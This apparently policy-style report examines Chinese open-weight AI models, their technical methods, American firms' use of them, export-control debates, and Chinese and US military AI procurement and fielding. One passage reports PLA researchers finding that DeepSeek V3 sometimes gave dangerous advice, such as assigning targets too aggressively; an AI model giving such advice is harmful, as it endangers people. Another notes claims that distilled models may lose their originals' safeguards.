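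c = W_down · h

keys = W_K · c

values = W_V · c

Each W is a table of numbers that the model learns during training, so it also learns what it can leave out of c. The model stores only the 512 numbers in c and another 64 that record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers instead of 32,768, so the 100,000-token text now fits in about 7 gigabytes.

The saving is smaller compared with models that already use less memory. In the largest version of Llama 3.1, groups of heads share their keys and values, and the same text takes about 52 gigabytes, roughly seven times as much as in V3. That saving still helps a company with few chips, because each chip can serve more customers at once.

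DeepSeek's other influential method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The software needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. In the older standard method, a second model, often as large as the one in training, estimates how well each answer is likely to turn out. DeepSeek removed the second model in a February 2024 paper on mathematics. The model in training answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

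A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

A_i is the advantage of answer i. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets one answer right:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.25) | Advantage (divided by 0.433) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 48 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first answer's tokens more likely and the other three answers' tokens less likely. If three answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so the method gives more weight to a rare success on a hard question. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

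To keep any one update from going too far, the software maximises a limited version of the advantage for each token:

min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, there is no further gain from making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in a single round. DeepSeek's version also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself.

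Other researchers soon found faults in GRPO and published corrections, which American companies then used. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of the American programming tool Cursor, describes two changes to GRPO. Following a paper by researchers in Singapore, the team removed a term that biased the model towards answers of certain lengths. The team also stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

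The second change keeps small differences in reward from producing large advantages. For example, four correct answers might receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98 because the last has a minor fault of style. With the division, the first three get advantages of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, the same as if it had been completely wrong. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.015.

### American models and products built on Chinese work

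Cursor took a base model from China as well as a training method. After it launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One of its founders called leaving this out of the launch announcement "a miss", and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model, through an "authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, a hosting company (Dataconomy). The technical report also names K2.5 as the base.

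It is less clear how much of Composer 2 is Chinese. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, so Cursor would have added roughly 1.7 × 10^25. Cursor trained the model further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Composer 2.5, which came out in May, started from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's share of the compute rose to 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

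These shares understate what Cursor gained. Without K2.5, Cursor would have had to pay for the quarter that the model supplied, for experiments like those Moonshot ran beforehand, and for a team that knew how to train a trillion-parameter model. Robinson said Cursor would do its own full training in future.

Other American companies use Chinese weights in a similar way. The San Francisco company Harvey built its first in-house legal model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, as the state-owned Global Times was pleased to report (Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). Two House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and published their findings in November. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, summarises what the companies told them:

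- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food-delivery company, uses 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but has set no timetable.

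Chinese work also shapes American models that contain no Chinese weights. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, released an open model called Inkling. It trained Inkling from scratch, but says the model's system of experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", nearly the same words DeepSeek had used about Llama. In such a system, a router sends each token to a few of the model's experts. Inkling's router picks six of 256 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. Inkling also uses DeepSeek's method for keeping the router from overloading a few experts.

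Thinking Machines did not copy multi-head latent attention. Instead, Inkling saves memory by having most layers look back over only a short stretch of text. The company generated its first post-training examples with open models, including Kimi K2.5. It says that this step used a small fraction of the compute and that most went to reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks. Lambert makes a similar point about Chinese models that learn from American ones, saying that distillation gives them an early boost but most of their improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

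### How widely do people use Chinese models?

Chinese models lead on some measures of use but trail far behind on others. The OpenRouter figure below comes from *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune (Gul, 2026).

| Measure | Period | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that other people made from Qwen, on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Over 113,000 | Counterpoint Research |
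| Ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face | November to December 2025 | Seven were Chinese | Luong |
| Share of tokens on OpenRouter | Within a year of release in 2025 | Xiaomi's MiMo models alone had nearly a fifth | Gul |
| Visits to chatbot websites worldwide | August 2025 | 93% went to American models | Luong, citing RAND |
| Monthly visits to the leading chatbots | December 2025 | ChatGPT 5.7 billion, DeepSeek 451 million | Luong |

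Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, counts compressed copies and combinations of other models as derivatives, along with new products. One person can upload dozens that nobody uses. The total also depends on the definition, and it passes 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" by its uploader is included.

Downloads aren't a reliable count of users either. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, and an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts. In late 2025 the most downloaded model was ByteDance's Tarsier2-Recap-7b, a video-captioning model that few people outside the field have heard of. The figures also leave out much of the use inside China, where the government restricts access to Hugging Face and developers can use Alibaba's ModelScope instead.

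OpenRouter's rankings change too fast to show a lasting preference. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was in the top three at the end of June 2026, but three other Chinese models had overtaken it by September. Customers who can change models by editing a line of code will switch when a cheaper one appears.

Website visits have the opposite bias. They count people who open ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but not an Airbnb guest who is talking to Qwen without knowing it. Spending figures also omit that guest, because Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

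Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, roughly estimated that 80% of American startups that choose open models build on Chinese ones. The figure is widely repeated, including by Luong, as a share of all American startups, which is almost certainly too high. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reached the vaguer but safer conclusion that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is "hard to track".

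Chinese models therefore seem popular with developers who want something cheap to adapt, while most chatbot users still choose an American one. The popularity with developers helps China's reputation among engineers but has so far brought its AI companies little revenue.

### How long before a capability becomes free to download?

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April, for example, Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

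An eight-point gap is large for a four-month lag, since the leading score normally takes about seven months to rise that far. The gap was this large because closed models had just improved unusually quickly. GPT-5.1 had scored just under 150 in November 2025, five months before GPT-5.5 Pro. Open models had reached the level closed models were at only about four months earlier, but at the normal pace they would need longer than that to catch up.

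This lag is shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average since 2023, but the two figures cover different periods and different groups of models. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American ones are open. In the spring of 2026, though, the best open model was usually also the best Chinese model.

For the risk from dangerous capabilities, how far open models trail closed ones may matter more than how far China trails the US, because nobody can cut off the users of a downloaded model. Lambert, who favours open models, calls the open models' lag a "natural buffer" and wants governments to use the time to prepare. He thinks that even Anthropic's Mythos would do relatively minor harm if it were open today, but he does not expect the same of later models.

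### The "two loops" argument

In the March 2026 staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong makes the most ambitious case that openness will help China in the long run. Luong bases the argument on two "loops," in which each step is supposed to strengthen the one before.

The digital loop starts when a Chinese company publishes a model. Developers around the world adopt and adapt it, then share their improvements. Chinese companies use those improvements to make better models, which attract more developers. ByteDance, for example, built its popular captioning model on one of Alibaba's models.

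The physical loop takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. Open models make AI cheap for manufacturers to use. The machines then produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, companies train better models on it, and those models can be used for more tasks. Small models are enough for most of these tasks and do not need the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American export controls, which target frontier model training, barely affect the physical loop.

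The digital loop exists, but many of its benefits do not return to China. When Airbnb adapts Qwen on American servers, Alibaba receives neither the conversations nor the improved model. Cursor improved Composer with extra training, and Moonshot can learn only from what Cursor published about it. Americans can also use the improvements that developers share, as Inkling shows. China gains most when its own companies build on each other's models, as ByteDance did with Alibaba's Qwen, though that example does not show that Qwen itself improved as a result.

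There is less evidence for the physical loop. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong, where AI inspected products using data from high-definition cameras. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that AI was useful in one factory. Evidence of a loop would also have to show that the factory's data led to a better model, and that other factories then used that model.

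Luong also reports obstacles to that step. Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. The country's data-security law limits what companies may share with each other, and manufacturers have reasons to keep production data from competitors. Beijing is trying to solve this with shared data platforms and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. It also subsidises power for data centres in several provinces, although those provinces were using only 20% to 30% of their data-centre capacity in mid-2025.

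The gap between Chinese and American models has not shrunk steadily, as one might expect if both loops were already strong, and it widened again in the autumn of 2026. Luong could fairly reply that the benefits should appear in robots and factories before general benchmarks. A better test would compare similar Chinese and foreign factories over several years to see whether those using more AI improve their models faster. Until someone does this, the physical loop is only a reasonable forecast about an economy with an enormous manufacturing base.

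Luong's account of the policy problem is more convincing. Small open models need few advanced chips, so export controls will do little to stop Chinese factories from using these models, whether or not the data helps produce better ones.

### Should Washington restrict Chinese open models?

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later spent billions of dollars removing it. The committees expect removing Chinese models to be just as slow and costly if they become established, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also regard free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Luong adds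 that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, China will shape the data formats and security of systems in other countries.

The committees' own evidence makes the Huawei comparison look overstated. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other models almost immediately. Rural carriers, by contrast, had to send workers up masts to replace Huawei equipment. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers also does not need the developer's help to keep it working.

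The comparison is stronger as a warning about security. When the committees opened the inquiry in April, they warned of risks to critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The committees accept that running the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Doing so does not rule out censored answers or faults that ordinary tests would miss. In November the committees warned that such risks would grow as the models became more capable.

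Companies will also find it harder to leave Chinese models if they have no comparable alternative. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight model at the price and performance the market wants, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025, and Nvidia and Thinking Machines have followed. But Thinking Machines says its Inkling model is not the strongest open model available. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Inkling scored 30% without tools, compared with 40% for GLM-5.2.

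American companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best weights private. Counterpoint Research says releasing them would turn a high-margin product into one anyone could copy. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert accepts the reasoning that cheap open models cut the profits closed developers would otherwise invest in larger models. But Lambert considers the result good for society, because AI spreads faster through the economy and a few companies have less power over it. Like Lambert, Ball has a stake in the answer, since OpenAI keeps its leading models closed.

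On this reasoning, Chinese open models could leave American companies with less money for compute, and so help preserve the capability lag even if China earns nothing from the models. There is little sign of this so far, as spending at OpenAI and Anthropic rose steeply in 2026.

The Trump administration has considered restrictions several times without adopting them. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, officials discussed putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described the question as still open in July. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.)

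Lambert's main objection to restrictions is that they would bind only Americans. Attackers abroad could still use Chinese weights to look for weaknesses in American systems, while defenders would be left with closed models that refuse many security tasks. Restrictions would also slow research and raise costs for companies such as Airbnb. Chinese developers could still use Llama, PyTorch and years of American papers. A general ban therefore looks like a poor way to protect the American lead in capability. Narrower rules, such as requiring power companies or hospitals to know which models they run, would address the security problem with fewer drawbacks.

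### Signs that Chinese developers are closing some models

Chinese companies may themselves limit what they release openly. Lambert thinks that most of them want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they published their weights for practical reasons. An unknown company in Beijing needed attention, users and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Once it has customers, it has less to gain by giving its models away.

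A shortage of computing power is another reason to release model weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing the weights could let other companies run the model on their own chips (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). This reason would weaken if Chinese companies obtained more chips.

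It is unclear whether Chinese companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba, the most prolific publisher of open models, has usually kept its largest ones private and sold access through its cloud business. But in July 2026 it announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The same week, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, which Lambert believes no senior Chinese leader had done before. MiniMax then kept its M4 model proprietary, however, and in October Moonshot had still not released the weights of K3.1 Pro. M4 and K3.1 Pro were the two best Chinese models at the end of the year.

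The government's position may also be less settled than Xi's speech suggests. Counterpoint Research mentions reports that Beijing is considering controls on foreign access to advanced Chinese model weights and training data. Such controls could not take back copies of K3 or the Qwen models already downloaded, but they would cut off newer Chinese models to Cursor, Harvey and other American companies that build on them. Those companies could switch to an American base model or train their own.

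## How is the Chinese military using AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models like anyone else. Public records show that PLA units have requested AI for almost every kind of military work and awarded thousands of contracts for it. The records rarely show troops using it day to day, partly because the PLA keeps such information secret and partly because much of what it buys is experimental.

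### Five levels of evidence

News reports often say that China's military "uses" an AI system when the evidence is a research paper or a request for bids. A system normally passes through several stages before troops depend on it, and each kind of evidence shows how far it has got:

| Level | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | Someone has an idea or a prototype | No unit may want it |
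| Tender (a request for bids) | A unit wants to buy it | No supplier may be able to make it |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to deliver it | It may arrive late or not work |
| Trial | Troops have tried it, for example in an exercise | They may reject it |
| Regular use (fielding) | Troops rely on it in their normal work | It may make little difference |

The top two levels are the hardest for outsiders to observe. The PLA publishes tenders because it needs bidders, but it has no reason to publish how well a targeting system works. A lack of evidence for regular use therefore doesn't show that regular use isn't happening. Units can also skip levels, since an officer can run a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer without a contract.

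In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly themselves alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show how much the machines can do without an operator, or whether any unit trains with them.

### What "intelligentized" warfare means

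The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization means linking them through data networks, and intelligentization means using AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. The PLA's official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three and develop them together, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, an annual report to Congress.

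The PLA's main concept for fighting the United States, multi-domain precision warfare, is to treat the American military as a system of sensors, communication links, command posts and weapons, and to strike the points on which the rest depends. For example, the PLA might attack the radar aircraft that gives a fleet its targeting data instead of trying to sink every ship. AI would sort through data from satellites, drones and radar quickly enough to find that aircraft before it moves.

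The Pentagon says that in 2024 the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare and experimenting with the technology. The term therefore describes a goal more than how the PLA would fight today. The Pentagon has a reason to stress Chinese progress, because Congress reads its report before setting the defence budget, so its caution here is fairly credible.

### What the PLA asks for

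The largest public study of what the PLA wants comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders and similar notices from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out and translate the notices, then read a large subset themselves. Some of the requests were very specific:

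- For commanders, one unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted systems that would predict political unrest from news and social media.
- For intelligence and targeting, many units wanted to find ships and submarines, for instance by recognising the sound of a submarine in sonar data. Others wanted to combine satellite images, drone video and radar to track targets on land.
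- For psychological warfare, one unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages.
- For base security, one request listed over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.

Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away. None of the notices was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is running many cheap experiments to see what works. The short deadlines fit this explanation, but they could also mean that some units were buying finished commercial products.

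The study has clear limits, which its authors acknowledge. It leaves out classified purchases and cannot show whether any tender led to a working system. Its definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual reality and data collection. Outsiders would struggle to check the findings because the notices are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents.

### Who wins the contracts

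An earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. One purchase can produce several notices and the PLA may not announce every award, so dividing 2,857 by the 9,000 tenders would not give the share that led to contracts.

The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that included a price added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these purchases made up roughly a thousandth of its spending. The PLA probably buys its most expensive and sensitive AI through classified contracts, which this total would not include.

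McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90, more than any other company. But 243 of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies still received much more money, with an average contract of about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the firms that reported no state ownership.

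Firms with no reported state ownership can still have ties to the state. The most successful of these firms, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build the government's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were among its later owners. McFaul and colleagues expect many of the other firms to have indirect or hidden ties to the state as well.

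The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%, which does not match its own counts). CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an older study, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in records from 2020. The two studies count different things, so the gap between their figures doesn't show how fast buying has grown since 2020.

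### DeepSeek, Qwen and American models

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Twelve PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products.

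The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. It also notes that the PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day. DeepSeek is therefore popular among units that want a language model, but those units account for a tiny part of what the PLA buys.

In October 2026, SCSP reported documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A congressional report the following month said the PLA had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models on isolated internal networks to write software and operate AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA had also issued a tender for servers that could run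 DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The tender isn't evidence that the PLA has used these models in drills, despite the article's headline.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China devoted an annex of that report to Z.ai. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The visits suggest a direct relationship, but what the two sides discussed is not public. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, and military links strengthen their case.

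Researchers connected with the PLA have also built on American models. In June 2024, a group that included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use based on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Meta said this use was unauthorised because its licence forbids military applications.

A 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber-warfare, shows how a closed American model can also help the Chinese military. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run entirely inside military networks, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. If the code was as sensitive as Aaj News suggests, the unit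 apparently sent military secrets to an American company's servers.

This example comes from Reuters' July review of military research, described in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* makes the stronger claim that Chinese models distilled partly from Western ones are already in military use, and warns that they may have lost the originals' safeguards. Most of the public evidence for this is academic research, the lowest level in the table above. GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama, two of the models the researchers used, were well behind the best American models when the papers came out, so the researchers evidently did not need the latest models for this work.

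### Which uses have got furthest?

The evidence reaches different levels for different uses:

| Use | Example | Level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command decisions | A $167,000 system to help people and machines make decisions together | Contract | McFaul and colleagues |
| Intelligence analysis | iFlytek Digital's software for processing and translating speech | Contract | McFaul and colleagues |
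| Intelligence analysis | Automated detection and tracking of targets by satellites in low orbit | Early fielding | Pentagon |
| Drone swarms | Software for groups of underwater drones to adapt to a changed mission | Contract | McFaul and colleagues |
| Drone swarms | A DeepSeek-based method for swarms that target other drones and light aircraft | Patent | The Jerusalem Post |
| Ground robots | Robot dogs that scout in packs and clear explosives | Tender | The Jerusalem Post |
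| Ground robots | Armed robot dogs in military drills | Trial | The Jerusalem Post |
| Cyber training | Practice networks with "intelligent attack" functions | Tender | ChinaTechNews |

The strongest evidence that the PLA uses AI concerns its satellites. The Pentagon says the PLA is "investing in and fielding" this satellite technology, but doesn't say how much of it depends on AI or how accurate it is. It also reports that AI and unmanned systems appear increasingly often in PLA exercises, which is evidence that the PLA is testing them. Admiral Paparo's general remarks about the PLA's use of AI are consistent with the Pentagon's account.

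The most striking claims are about decision support, and they have the weakest evidence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison also looks doubtful, because the planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds. The system's speed, about 208 scenarios a second, suggests that simulation software did most of the assessment, with DeepSeek perhaps setting up the scenarios or summarising the results.

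Some products have no known military buyer. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour while supporting troops. Party officials promoted it as an example of China catching up in its arms race with the United States. A product launch gives less information about the PLA's plans than a tender would, because Norinco chose to build the vehicle and had an incentive to advertise it.

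There is little evidence on how the PLA uses AI in logistics. CSET's definition of AI-related contracts covers logistics systems, and the Pentagon says the PLA wants highly efficient supply networks. The congressional report says the PLA has also shown interest in using AI to write medical records and help doctors make decisions. Routine work like this could easily become the PLA's most common use of AI, because commercial products already do it and mistakes are usually less dangerous than in targeting. But no public figures show how common it is.

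### What speeds up adoption

The PLA can draw on a large civilian industry. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the government encourages commercial firms and universities to work for the military. Private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and the Jamestown Foundation suggests they respond to new technology faster than state-owned ones. In the CSET data, firms with no reported state ownership won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. These rates are approximate because each contract notice lists at most the three most competitive bids.

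The PLA's opening to new suppliers has limits. Many tenders require a company to have operated for at least three years, which excludes most startups. Winning a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA awards by invitation, so some firms may bid mainly to gain access to those.

Open weights also make adoption easier. A PLA unit can run DeepSeek's model on a network with no internet connection and train it further on classified documents, without relying on a foreign company. Chinese writers call this independence "algorithmic sovereignty".

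Xi's repeated orders to the PLA to speed up intelligentization also help, and the 2027 goal gives officers a deadline. But this pressure can also encourage units and suppliers to call ordinary software "intelligent", and a keyword count would include some of it. Part of the growth in AI contracts may therefore reflect a change in wording.

### What slows it down

Chinese military writers are often less confident than American officials about the PLA's progress. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. The writers generally saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding it. The articles are now old, and some of the writers may have exaggerated the problem to win funding.

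Corruption has disrupted the organisations that buy China's weapons. China removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023, probably because of corruption in his earlier job running weapons procurement, according to the Pentagon. Admiral Miao Hua, who oversaw the PLA's political work, came under investigation in November 2024. A CSIS database lists more than 100 senior officers removed in the purges. AI contracts kept increasing in 2024, so the purges evidently did not stop small purchases. But they may have slowed the large programmes that turn successful experiments into standard equipment, because officials who fear investigation might delay decisions.

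The PLA has not fought a war in decades and has never used its current equipment and command structure in combat. It therefore has little battlefield data of its own for training or testing AI. It tries to compensate by studying the war in Ukraine, running computer simulations and training against units that imitate American forces. A model trained on these exercises could perform well in them but badly against actual American forces.

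The Chinese military is short of data in other areas too. Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues read were for basic measurements, such as underwater noise, temperature and salinity. A navy needs these before software can pick out a submarine from the background. In space surveillance, most of the AI-related requests were still for collecting data for later use with AI.

PLA leaders doubt their officers' ability to make good decisions, which is one reason they want AI to advise them, but some PLA researchers also doubt the AI. The Jamestown Foundation cites researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones. They preferred V3, which they described as more compact, but warned that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. However, DeepSeek built R1 from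 V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, so the researchers may have meant one of the smaller distilled models.

Other Chinese evaluations found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when networks were under strain, and that the tests were too small to be reliable. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. Human control would help only if officers could recognise bad advice from AI, and the PLA's leaders already doubt those officers' judgement.

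Chips are the obstacle Washington can influence most. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with close military ties cited Nvidia's A100 chip. Only 15 cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington banned sales of the A100 to China in 2022, but the applications don't show whether the researchers bought their chips before or after the ban. The Pentagon believes smugglers have probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American chips for projects that could have military uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

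Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who runs a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, says the country already makes more than enough for all its military needs. That is probably truer of running models than of developing them, and the supplier 100 Trust already sells the PLA servers built mainly on Huawei chips. Export controls may therefore do more to limit the models that Chinese companies can offer the PLA than to stop the PLA from using the ones it already has.

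## Does the United States field military AI more slowly than China?

American forces use AI on a larger scale than public records show for the PLA, and they have used it in war. But the Pentagon has been slow to field drones, and its staff waited almost nine months for ChatGPT after officials said it was coming soon. Whether the United States is slower therefore depends on the kind of AI, and any comparison relies on records that are much fuller for the United States than for China.

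### From decision to use

On the five levels of evidence applied to the PLA, some American systems have reached the highest, regular use, while others have not:

| System | Decision | First use | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven targeting software | April 2017 | December 2017 | Over 100,000 users by September 2026 | Regular use, including in war |
| Replicator drones | August 2023 | First deliveries in May 2024 | Hundreds by the deadline of August 2025, instead of thousands | Early fielding |
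| GenAI.mil chatbot service | Announced December 2025 | December 2025 | 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026 | Regular use |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026 | Planned for October 2027 | Officials are choosing a commander | Not yet operating |

The Pentagon put Project Maven to use within a year. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set it up in April 2017 to build software that could pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and analysts in the Middle East were using the software by the end of that year. Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its staff protested. The data-analysis company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets.

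The Pentagon's Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), which quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. The order came almost nine years after the project began.

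The Replicator program was meant to be just as fast. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She wanted several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months. Troops received the first ones after nine months. The Pentagon kept most of the exact numbers secret, but press reports put the total at the deadline in the hundreds. Some of the chosen drones were unreliable or slow to manufacture, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together.

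In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) obtained the plan for setting it up and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials were to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and name a commander by 7 January 2027, so that the command could begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs a law, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass one. Even if the plan stays on schedule, the command will start more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator.

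The Pentagon moved much faster with chatbots. GenAI.mil gives about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, mostly for office work. In September Mazol said that 1.7 million of them had used it and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

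These figures are probably right about the scale of the growth, but they are not precise. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly user count higher than Mazol's total. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

### AI in combat

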